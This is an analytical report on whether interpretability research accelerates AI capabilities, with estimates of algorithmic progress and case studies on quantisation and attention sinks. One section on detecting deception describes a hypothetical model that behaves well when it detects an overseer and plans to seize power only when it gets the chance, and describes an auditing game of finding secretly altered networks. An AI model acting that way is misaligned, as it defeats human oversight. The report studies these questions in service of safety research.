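Lucius Bushnaq, whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan also collected, agreed that interpretability had not meaningfully improved capabilities. He thought this was largely because interpretability was "really bad". He estimated that to align a model properly and detect deception, researchers would probably need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, with no training, that performed about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He expected that level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. He thought developers had found existing designs mostly by poorly informed guesswork, so those designs were probably far from the best possible with the same hardware and data.

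A comment under the post argued more generally that understanding a network helps people align it and make it more capable in roughly equal proportion. The commenter allowed that some insights may help one goal more, but said researchers often won't know which goal until years after publication. They compared this to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into one part for nuclear reactors and another for bombs.

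Others thought researchers could help alignment without speeding up capabilities if they chose their topics carefully. A commenter on the H3 post recommended studying models' values, and cited activation additions, a method that changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen set of numbers to its activations. The commenter thought Anthropic's broad study of transformers was more likely to help capabilities, because researchers who study models broadly discover whatever is easiest to find, and little of that concerns alignment. Someone replied that narrow research helps only with known problems, while ambitious research might reveal others.

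The record before 2015 fits the proportional view poorly, since Hochreiter's short formula led to a much larger improvement than Zeiler and Fergus's detailed study of learned features. The size of a capability gain seems to depend more on which fact researchers discover than on how much they understand overall. This weakens Bushnaq's argument that gains must rise with usefulness for safety, but it also means that researchers can't count on weak interpretability tools to produce only small capability gains.

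Bushnaq's explanation of the record remains plausible for studies of learned features, because interpretability still trails the systems it studies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI as a whole is further ahead than efforts to interpret it and is advancing very quickly. He also thinks recent breakthroughs have given interpretability a real chance of success. If he is right, records from when interpretability tools were poor will become less useful for predicting spillover into capabilities.

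### Influence that leaves no trace

Two commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued about how much Olah's explanations had helped ordinary engineers. One pointed out that university courses often used his work, and would have wanted to hire him if the goal were to build advanced AI as fast as possible. The other thought that courses used the work because it was interesting and well presented, and that engineers benefited more from learning to debug programs and use software libraries.

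Two commenters discussed betting on the results of a survey in which good machine learning engineers would name the ten best things to read. The sceptic put the odds at about four to one against any of Olah's interpretability pieces being among the ten most mentioned, or a 20% chance that at least one would be. The other commenter would bet on Olah only at two to one in their own favour, which makes sense if the chance is at least a third. On this measure, they disagreed less than they seemed to in their argument. The survey would show only what engineers recommend, and they might recommend an explanation that never changed how they build models.

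A similar exchange took place in October 2024. One participant thought Olah had shaped how a huge number of people think about deep learning, and had probably contributed to better decisions about capabilities. The participant compared this influence to that of *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook popular with leading researchers. It is hard to name an advance the book produced, but the participant was confident it had helped. The person who had cited the bitter lesson answered that the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere, and asked for an example of interpretability work that had strongly affected people's intuitions about capabilities.

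An example would strengthen the objection, but the lack of one proves little, since engineers rarely record where their hunches came from. The better answer to the objection is that engineers could have developed many of the same hunches from other sources. One commenter noted that Olah's article on backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, closely resembled explanations in a public Stanford course. Without the article, most readers would probably have learned the same thing slightly later. This answer is less convincing for original findings such as induction heads, which had no textbook equivalent.

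The textbook comparison also weakens the case for secrecy. A good mathematics book helps safety researchers as well as everyone else, and few people would withhold it because some readers build more capable AI. If interpretability research has helped people in the same broad way, the worry applies to much other education and research too.

### Gains that companies keep to themselves

When the same person said that interpretability had made no major contribution, another commenter asked how sure anyone could be that they would hear about one. A company that found a cheaper way to train models by studying their internals would have good commercial reasons not to publish it. The answer covered known techniques, such as new ways of steering models and more efficient alternatives to attention, and gave reasons to doubt that they were very useful, but it did not explain how outsiders would learn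 about a secret one.

People also disagreed about what interpretability teams inside AI companies are trying to do. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post guessed that Anthropic's team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company with capabilities. Another thought the team more likely chose its research almost independently, and that the company influenced it mainly through hiring and culture. Neither offered direct evidence. Even a team with no interest in capabilities could help colleagues improve them by sharing its results internally.

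Performance data puts a rough limit on how much secret methods could have mattered. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained most of the performance of the best models they studied. That leaves room for undisclosed improvements, but makes it less likely that one company had a secret method much more important than compute. The limit is rough because the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, and a statistical model could then attribute some of the gains from those methods to compute. It also covers all secret methods together, and interpretability would account for only some of them.

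Safety researchers who follow the advice of Soares or of Hobbhahn and Chan make the public record even less complete. If they withhold the findings most likely to improve capabilities, the published ones will look safer than the research as a whole. Papers that introduce new techniques bias the record in the other direction, because researchers have reasons to exaggerate how well their own techniques work. The sceptic in the 2024 discussion warned against relying on such papers. Hyena's early advantage, for example, faded.

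### Rare advances and clean records

Chan himself also cautioned that few capability advances last, so each case gives little information, but a single one inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect. He and Hobbhahn likewise warned in their post that publishing five minor results without harm does not show that a major one would be safe.

Suppose that 100 interpretability findings have produced no large capability gain. If each had a 3% chance of producing one, there would be about a 5% chance that none did, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only rates above about 3%, and at that rate the next 100 findings would produce three large gains on average. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 findings with no large gain. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, which Bushnaq would dispute.

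A defender can answer that the same calculation applies to any research with a clean record, so it gives no particular reason to fear interpretability. One commenter argued that people who aren't trying to get more out of training are unlikely to do so by accident, because it is difficult and many others are already trying. Another pointed out that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so published interpretability findings should help the smaller field proportionally more. The argument about accidental improvements applies less well to researchers who also want to build better systems, and *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* gives the field engineering goals as well as scientific ones.

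Researchers also have some idea which topics might lead to a large gain in capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a method for separating overlapping concepts in a network would be less risky than a basic insight into transformers that revealed such concepts everywhere. A commenter on the H3 post was more worried about research that locates optimisation procedures inside networks. If such guesses are reliable, researchers can treat a few topics carefully and publish most other work. But Nanda considered this overlap of concepts, called superposition, one of the field's biggest open problems and well worth the risk of advancing capabilities. People might therefore want to restrict some of the topics that safety researchers most want to understand.

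### If it can't improve models, can it make them safe?

If understanding models does too little to improve them, as the reply assumes, it may also do too little to make them safe. A commenter on the H3 post observed that interpretability had led to as few lasting improvements in alignment as in capabilities. Nanda accepted that researchers should plan for success, and said that if they stayed this bad at interpretability, they should give up and do something else.

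The best answer is that detecting a fault may take less understanding than building something better. Suppose that developers train 1,000 models, 200 of which have a dangerous hidden fault, and a tool flags 70% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. The developers discard the 140 faulty and 80 sound models. Of the 780 that remain, 60 are faulty, so the risk per model falls from 20% to about 8%. To end up with 1,000 models, the developers need about 28% more training runs, but they don't need to know how to make a model more capable.

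The tool helps only if it flags faulty models more often than sound ones. If it flagged 10% of both, the risk would stay at 20%. Olah's team practised detecting faults in what they called an auditing game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it classified images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. This tests whether people can find faults without building better models. However, the game did not include a network that tried to hide its faults, as a deceptive model might.

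Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, doubted that detecting deception was within reach. Nanda had called it a "much lower bar" than fully auditing a model, and suggested researchers might do it by examining random parts of the network. Segerie did not see how understanding a random mechanism would reveal deception. He cited Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offered some means to combat deception, and judged that the field had reached level 2.

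He also quoted Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when researchers inspect it. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, but would form one if it were put there. Similarly, a model might behave well whenever it detects an overseer and start planning to seize power only when it gets the chance, so a tool that looked for existing plans would find no such plan before then.

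Another answer depends on what alternatives people have to interpretability. A developer who wants a more capable model can add compute, improve the data or test more variants, so a modest insight into the model's internals may add nothing. The same insight could be valuable to someone trying to make a model safe, who may have fewer alternatives. A commenter on the H3 post made the general argument that another way to do something easy may be useless, while a first workable way to do something hard can help enormously. On this view, weak understanding can matter for safety even if empirical search is a better way to improve capabilities.

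Segerie thought that safety researchers had better alternatives too. They could question a model, attack it with difficult inputs, or read the reasoning it writes out before answering. He guessed that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, the discovery would probably have come from ordinary prompting. He also thought developers would find it easier to turn an insight into a faster model than into better oversight, because they have clear measures of capability but not of safety. If he is right on both points, interpretability could speed up AI capabilities without being enough to make AI safe.

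Better safety tools can have commercial value. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* points out that ChatGPT could not have gained 100 million users so quickly without being helpful, and describes getting AI to do what people want as the fastest way to grow the industry. A detector that made models more reliable could therefore bring in more money for development even if it taught researchers nothing about how to design them. The premises of the bitter-lesson reply do not cover this effect, because it does not depend on insights leading to better methods.

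Some newer tools answer questions about a model's activations without explaining how the model works. They could also weaken the link between safety and design, since they might help people monitor a model while giving engineers few ideas for improving it. The post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such a tool can report that a model was thinking about being evaluated when its activations contain no such thought. Developers would then need another way to check the tool, possibly including the detailed understanding they had hoped to do without.

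Much of the disagreement is about which benefits come first. Olah expected significant returns from interpretability before it accelerated capabilities, while Soares expected serious capability gains before it "saves us". Both could be right if crude auditing comes first, then insights that beat search, and only later the understanding needed to control very powerful systems. The bitter-lesson reply would then be a reasonable defence of publishing early auditing work, but it would fail before interpretability reached its most ambitious safety goals. The reply is weaker on Bushnaq's view, because he thinks even detecting deception requires the kind of understanding that would probably transform capabilities.

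## How much measured algorithmic progress came from understanding

The forum arguments about capability spillover relied mostly on individual examples, which can't show how much of AI's progress came from understanding networks. But researchers have measured how much less compute training now needs, and some have attributed parts of that reduction to particular inventions. Those figures, combined with the reasons inventors gave for their designs, provide a rough estimate of how much understanding contributed.

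### Better methods and more compute, 2014 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used test results from about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They related each model's loss to its size, its training data and its publication date. Their formula treats better methods as if they enlarged the network and its data by a constant percentage every year:

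loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. Ho and colleagues fitted the other numbers to the data. If a 2020 model has lower loss than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, then under the formula, the difference counts as the effect of better methods.

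"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a 22,000-fold reduction. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same years. Gundlach and colleagues, who later tried to explain the 22,000-fold figure, give the period as 2012 to 2023 and the growth in compute as ten-million-fold.

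With Ho and colleagues' own dates, the two factors multiply to a 22-billion-fold increase. Logarithms are a natural way to divide credit between factors that multiply, because a hundredfold gain is two tenfold gains. On this scale, compute supplied 58% of the increase and better methods 42%. In a separate calculation of what reduced prediction error, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to algorithms. Both results support the reply's first premise, though they also allow a substantial contribution from better methods.

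The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. Methods and compute also improved at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI adds that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for such biases could reduce the estimated progress about tenfold. The formula also doesn't separate the effect of better training text from the effect of using the same text better.

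### Retraining old and new designs

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the total gain by measuring how much individual changes contributed. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input to each main component instead of normalising after it | 1.87 |
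| AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the original transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units instead of GELU units | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Multiplying gains that were measured separately overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer without the newer normalisation, position encoding, units and learning-rate schedule. Based on the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare testing one component at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The combination may run worse than the original Model T, so the test exaggerates how much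 the modern engine contributed.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, with the transformers running from about 1.6 million to 29 million weights. In each family, the loss followed a power law:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro ones and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the avoidable loss by about 19% for a modern transformer and 14% for an LSTM. An LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times more compute to get the same 19% cut, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute, without any new invention. The retro and modern transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the changes between them saved a roughly constant factor of compute.

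The other gain that depended on scale came from correcting the balance between network size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model DeepMind trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older Kaplan rule gives about 50 billion weights and 43 billion training tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens. Using the Chinchilla formula, a developer could reach the same loss as with the Kaplan rule using 3.7 times less compute. Ho and colleagues had independently calculated a gain of two to four times for the largest models.

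Extended to the same budget, which represents the compute levels of 2023, the results give a total saving of about 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers scaled by the older rule | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% |

Each factor's share is its natural logarithm divided by that of the total. The transformer's share is ln 352 ÷ ln 3,360, or 5.86 ÷ 8.12. The factor of 2.6 for other changes roughly matches the measured 1.33 multiplied by a factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier studies of mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token.

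Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still about 6.5 times the reconstruction. Better data and better tokenization could account for most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates of up to 3-fold for data and about 1.7-fold for tokenization, or roughly 5-fold combined, but considered them too uncertain to include. The difference also depends on the dates used. If the compute needed halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, the saving would be 93,000-fold, about 28 times the reconstruction.

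The 3,360-fold total is uncertain too. The largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual approximation, so the calculation extrapolates the curves across nearly five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The researchers did no experiments on training data, and their account stops in 2023. But the transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for most of the reconstructed gain in all their sensitivity tests.

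### Why researchers made these changes

The transformer is the hardest case to classify, and it accounts for by far the largest share of the measured progress. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) emphasised that the design could run more in parallel and needed much less training time. An LSTM must finish processing one word before starting the next, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text together. This suits graphics processors, which perform thousands of operations at once.

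Vaswani and colleagues compared attention with recurrence on the computation per layer, how much of it could run in parallel, and the length of the path signals travel between distant words. The path criterion came from research on vanishing gradients, including Hochreiter's. The other two concern hardware and the amount of computation.

"Attention Is All You Need" includes a calculation much like Glorot and Bengio's. An attention score is the sum of d products, each of a query number and a key number. If these numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the score has variance d. With d = 64, scores typically differ from zero by about 8. Scores that spread out can give one word nearly all the attention and leave almost no gradient for adjusting the scores. Dividing each score by √d, here 8, restores a variance of 1.

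The transformer therefore owed something to an understanding of signals, but its inventors didn't discover it by studying what a trained network had learned. They looked at trained attention patterns after designing the model, and presented easier interpretation as a possible side benefit. Attention was first added to translation networks, which had to compress each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. Those networks did worse on long sentences, which researchers could see in test scores without examining activations.

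Chinchilla scaling is a clear case of empirical search. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted curves to the results.

Researchers developed mixture-of-experts models mainly to store more in a network without using more compute on each token. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) traces the idea to 1991 and stresses that its success in large models depended on spreading the experts across many processors. Inspection did help Shazeer and colleagues address one fault in 2017. They noticed that the part of the network that chooses experts kept selecting the same few, which then improved faster and became even likelier choices, so they added a term to the loss that rewards more even use.

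Normalisation methods came partly from understanding. Layer normalisation was an adaptation of batch normalisation for networks where batches were inconvenient. In 2019, OpenAI moved the normalisation to the input of each component in GPT-2, citing a similar arrangement in residual networks. Kaiming He and colleagues had supported that arrangement with an analysis of how signals pass through many layers. A theoretical explanation of why this placement stabilises transformers followed in 2020. RMSNorm mainly removed a calculation that its inventors suspected was unnecessary.

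Rotary encoding has the clearest mathematical derivation, which did not require inspecting a trained network. The method treats pairs of numbers in a query or key as arrows and turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the word's position. Suppose the angle is 30° per position, and a query arrow and a key arrow start out parallel with length 1. At positions 3 and 1 they have turned by 90° and 30°, so their dot product is cos 60°, or 0.5. At positions 10 and 8 the difference is again 60°, so the dot product is again 0.5. The words' positions therefore affect the score only through the distance between them, as the method's inventors had required.

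The optimiser Adam adjusts each weight using running averages of its gradient and of its squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves by about the same amount as one with a steady gradient of 10. Adam uses these measurements from inside the network at every step, but no person has to interpret them. Kingma and Ba created it in 2014 by combining two earlier optimisers, and others later found a mistake in their proof that it would converge. A decade after Adam's creation, researchers were still trying to explain why it suits transformers.

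SwiGLU came closest to plain trial. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer replaced part of each transformer layer with several kinds of gated unit, in which one calculation controls how much of another passes through. For an input x, SwiGLU computes

(Swish(xW) × xV) W₂

W, V and W₂ are sets of learned weights, and Swish(z) is z multiplied by the sigmoid of z. If xW is 2 and xV is 3, Swish(xW) is about 1.76, and multiplying that by xV gives about 5.3. Other versions replace Swish with a rectifier or a sigmoid, or omit it.

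*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) notes that Shazeer attributed the gains to "divine benevolence", and that the theoretical reasons for them remain poorly understood. His search still built on some understanding. Gates became popular through the LSTM, and Dauphin and colleagues introduced the first gated linear units hoping to help gradients pass through the network. This earlier work gave Shazeer a promising family of designs to search, but he couldn't predict from it which one would work best.

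### A rough estimate of understanding's share

No published study appears to measure how much algorithmic progress came from understanding networks. The following estimate is this report's own, based on Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. It depends on judgements about motives that reasonable people could dispute.

Suppose first that understanding gets full credit for normalisation and rotary encoding, and none for Chinchilla scaling, mixture of experts, SwiGLU or learning-rate schedules. The measured gain of 1.33 from the newer transformer components makes up about 3.5% of the logarithm of 3,360. Normalisation and rotary encoding supplied most of that, so they contribute about 3% of the total. If p is the fraction of the transformer's gain that came from understanding, the whole share is then

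3% + 72% × p

| Credit to understanding for the transformer | Understanding's share of the reconstructed gain |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One quarter | 21% |
| One third | 27% |
| One half | 39% |
| All | 75% |

A third is a defensible choice for p, because one of Vaswani and colleagues' three criteria concerned how signals travel. But they didn't say the criteria were equally important, and in their abstract they credit the design with better translations, more parallel computation and shorter training, without mentioning signal paths. The counterfactual contribution of the argument about signal paths may be smaller still, because the need for parallel computation might have led them to the same design without it.

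Adam makes little difference to these figures. Gundlach and colleagues used AdamW to train both the LSTMs and the transformers in their scaling runs, so comparing the two architectures doesn't measure Adam's benefit. Adding Adam's separate gain of 1.67 would raise the total slightly, and Adam would account for about 6% of it.

The narrow share, which counts only interpretability (the study of what trained networks have learned), is close to zero. None of the listed changes began with a researcher finding a learned mechanism and turning it into a better design. Some uncertainty remains because a factor of 6.5 is unexplained, which is 19% of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale. The narrow share would be 19% if interpretability had supplied all of that factor, but better data and tokenisation are much more likely explanations. If understanding in the broad sense gets a third of the credit for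 the transformer, its share of the full 22,000-fold gain is 22 to 41%.

Understanding accounts for an estimated 22% of the progress from better methods. Better methods supplied only 42% of the growth in effective compute, so understanding accounts for about 9% of the progress from methods and compute together.

Ho and colleagues' own estimate puts the transformer's gain at a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. On that estimate, the transformer would account for about 20% of the logarithm of the full saving, instead of 72% of the logarithm of the reconstructed one. Their formula treats the transformer as a fixed proportional reduction in loss and assigns other improvement to a steady trend over time, while Gundlach and colleagues let its advantage grow with compute. If understanding gets a third of the credit for the transformer, that would be only about 7% of the logarithm of the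 full saving. But most of the other gains would then have no known inventor, so nobody could say how much of them came from understanding.

The transformer's advantage grew over time, which also makes it harder to separate the invention's contribution from that of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers were about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 compute levels. Much of the later increase in that advantage came from training larger transformers. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress over the whole period might have been only about 20-fold. If we credit compute with the growth after 2017, the first premise has stronger support and inventors of every kind have a smaller role.

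The estimate leaves out earlier successes that both sides of the comparison share. It starts with the LSTM, so it doesn't count the gain from inventing the LSTM. The retro transformer keeps residual connections and a form of layer normalisation, so the estimate doesn't count their benefits either. The figures measure efficiency gains between particular designs, and can't show how much of deep learning would exist without any understanding of how signals travel through a network.

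The transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain, so whether the result supports the reply's second premise depends almost entirely on how one classifies the transformer. Most of the other 28% came from search and engineering. Defenders of the premise can reasonably call the transformer an engineering response to available hardware, but the numbers alone don't establish that.

### A theory for choosing learning rates

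Theory did come before practice with maximal update parametrisation (μP). Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed it by analysing mathematically how training changes as a network becomes extremely wide. They wanted to choose settings such as the learning rate on a small network and use them on a large one.

The problem comes from adding many numbers. Suppose a unit receives n inputs of similar size. When the weights are random, positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the typical output grows with √n. Initial weights with variance 1/n keep the output at a constant size, as in Glorot and Bengio's calculation. But training changes the weights in directions related to the inputs, so the changes tend to add up instead of cancelling. If Adam moves every weight by about η, the output can change by an amount proportional to nη. A network 16 times wider then changes its outputs 16 times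 as much at the same learning rate.

μP therefore makes Adam's learning rate for the weights between hidden layers inversely proportional to the width. If 0.01 works at width 256, the corresponding rate at width 4,096 is 0.000625. Other layers follow different rules. To check an implementation, engineers train networks of several widths for a few steps and confirm that the activations change by similar amounts.

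In 2022, Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, the size of a smaller GPT-3 model. The larger model outperformed OpenAI's published results for that size, and tuning used only 7% as much compute as the final training run. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, used μP in some of its language models the following year.

The theory made empirical search take much less compute, which is evidence against the reply's third premise insofar as it treats understanding and search as separate. But measurements of algorithmic progress barely capture this reduction, because a compute-equivalent gain normally counts only the training run that produces the final model. Before comparing their designs, Gundlach and colleagues had to find learning rates, using eight trial runs at each of 11 widths for every design. They then fitted a curve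 to predict the best rates at other sizes. Such work uses part of a developer's research budget, so reducing it frees resources even if the final model appears no more efficient.

μP also came from the mathematics of training and not from studying learned concepts. It belongs with the early work on gradients and starting weights, and it supports the worry about understanding in general more than the worry about interpretability research done for safety.

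### Gains since 2023

Later studies suggest that mixture of experts may have contributed more. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish methods that help at every scale from those that help mainly with large amounts of compute. They use early translation results to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from the transformer. They put the gain from mixture of experts at about 7-fold, compared with the 2-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues used. In their experiments with small GPT-style models, methods expected to help at every scale together reduced the compute needed by up to 3.5-fold. Methods expected to need more compute made the smallest models worse, but caught up with the baseline as model size increased.

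Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360 to about 11,800. The transformer's share would fall to 63%, and understanding's share, if it gets a third of the credit, would fall from 27% to around 24%. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of 7 and 20 from other studies, in which the benefit grew with compute. A factor of 20 would raise the reconstructed total above 22,000, so we can't tell from the totals how many smaller inventions remain unaccounted for.

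Newer estimates of the overall rate are no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold.

The range is wide because the calculation divides by a poorly known number and then takes an exponential. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast capability rises with compute from families of Llama models, each trained with a similar recipe. Capability rises by k when compute is multiplied by e (about 2.72), and their average k was 0.168. Better methods added about 0.297 capability units a year at fixed compute, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The Llama 3.1 family alone gave a smaller k of 0.12 and an annual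 gain of around 20-fold. The calculation also assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results make doubtful.

Much of the recent saving may come from data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten relatively easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12-fold saving and newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold saving. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains. Changing both gave a saving of only around 15-fold, compared with the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would suggest.

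The way developers improve data supports the reply's second premise. They compare mixtures of text, and some also train a classifier to predict which texts will improve a model's results. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many of these improvements empirically. But a text filter that helps a small model may help a large one less, because the large model can learn more from imperfect text. Forethought cites research in which the benefit of filtering declined as compute grew, until using all the data worked best.

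Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, brought a further gain that studies of initial training don't cover. Epoch AI's table of estimates puts the compute saving from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. These models also use more compute for each answer, so comparing training compute alone understates how much they need. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably helps large models more than small ones, but finds no conclusive evidence. Without a reliable breakdown of these gains, the estimate of how much understanding contributed up to 2023 can't simply be extended to current systems.

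Efficiency figures may also understate the value of work that makes large training runs possible. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training noticeably more stable. Patel and Han argue that better model designs mainly let developers use more compute without gradients exploding, memory running out or training becoming too slow. If a large run fails without a particular fix, no amount of extra compute can replace that fix, so its compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Studies of activations and gradients have historically been most useful for such faults, so understanding could have contributed more than its share of the measured savings.

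## Cheaper inference and steadier training from studying activations, from 2022

A compute-equivalent gain normally leaves out the cost of running a finished model, called inference. Since 2022, researchers have made inference cheaper and training steadier by measuring activations inside large transformers, and several major developers have adopted the results. These are the most plausible cases of findings about language models' internals being used in ordinary practice.

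### Outlier features and 8-bit inference

Developers usually store weights and activations as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation saves memory by rounding them to values that need fewer bits. A simple 8-bit method called absmax finds the largest absolute value in a list, scales the list so that this value becomes 127, and rounds every entry to a whole number:

stored value = round(127 × x / max|x|)

Dividing by the same scale approximately recovers the original numbers, but one very large entry makes all the others much less accurate. The table compares four ordinary activations with and without an outlier of 60 in the list.

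| Activation | Recovered without the outlier | Recovered with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.83 |

The outlier widens the gap between possible values from 0.024 to 0.47, so the smallest activation becomes zero and the next two become identical.

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) investigated why 8-bit methods that worked on small language models failed on large ones. They recorded the activations of transformers of increasing size and found that a few features, meaning fixed positions in the list of numbers passed between layers, had values up to 20 times larger than the rest. These outliers appeared in about a quarter of the layers in smaller models and in every layer at around 6.7 billion weights.

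At that size, a single text produced about 150,000 outliers, all in only six features. When Dettmers and colleagues set those features to zero, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing six random features raised it by about 0.1%. The model's performance evidently depended on the outliers, so simply deleting them would not work.

Giving each token its own scale didn't help much, because most tokens had outliers. But the outliers stayed in the same few features, so LLM.int8() multiplies those features in 16-bit precision and the other 99.9% of values in 8-bit. For a model with 13 billion weights, LLM.int8() matched the full-precision perplexity of 12.45, compared with 19.08 for plain absmax and 16.49 with a scale for each token.

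The method cut the memory needed for BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion weights, by a factor of 1.96. BLOOM ran at about its original speed, but models with fewer than 6.7 billion weights could become slower. Dettmers and colleagues released the software and added it to Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to run public models.

SmoothQuant, which researchers at MIT and NVIDIA published later in 2022, uses the same regularity. It divides an outlier feature by a number chosen in advance and multiplies the matching weights by the same number. With a factor of 10, for example, 60 × 0.02 becomes 6 × 0.2. The product is still 1.2, but the largest activation is ten times smaller. The large multiplications can then all run in 8-bit arithmetic, and SmoothQuant reports speedups of up to 1.56 times. NVIDIA included the method in its software for running language models.

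Some newer number formats don't require locating the outliers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two public models that store most of their weights in an average of 4.25 bits each. Every block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight, and an extreme value can reduce the precision of only the other 31 weights in its block. OpenAI also did the later training with the weights in this format. This approach came more from hardware design and training than from the study of outliers.

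### Attention sinks

A transformer generating text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and this cache grows with the text. Developers can limit its size by keeping only the most recent tokens, but models without special preparation broke down as soon as the first tokens left the cache.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, looked for the cause in the attention patterns of Llama-2-7B. They averaged the patterns over 256 short sentences and found that, above the first two layers, every head attended heavily to the first token. They called such tokens attention sinks. Their explanation relies on the softmax, the formula that converts a head's scores s into attention weights:

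weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

Attention weights always add up to 1, so they can't all be small even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is an easy place to put the surplus because every later token can attend to it. When the first token leaves the cache, the softmax denominator loses a large term and all the other weights rise sharply.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the first tokens mattered because of their meaning. With room for 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book when it kept only the most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

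The resulting method, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first four tokens in the cache. With it, models ran stably on up to 4 million tokens, and up to 22.2 times faster than with a workable alternative that recomputed the recent keys and values at every step. The model still can't use text that has left the cache.

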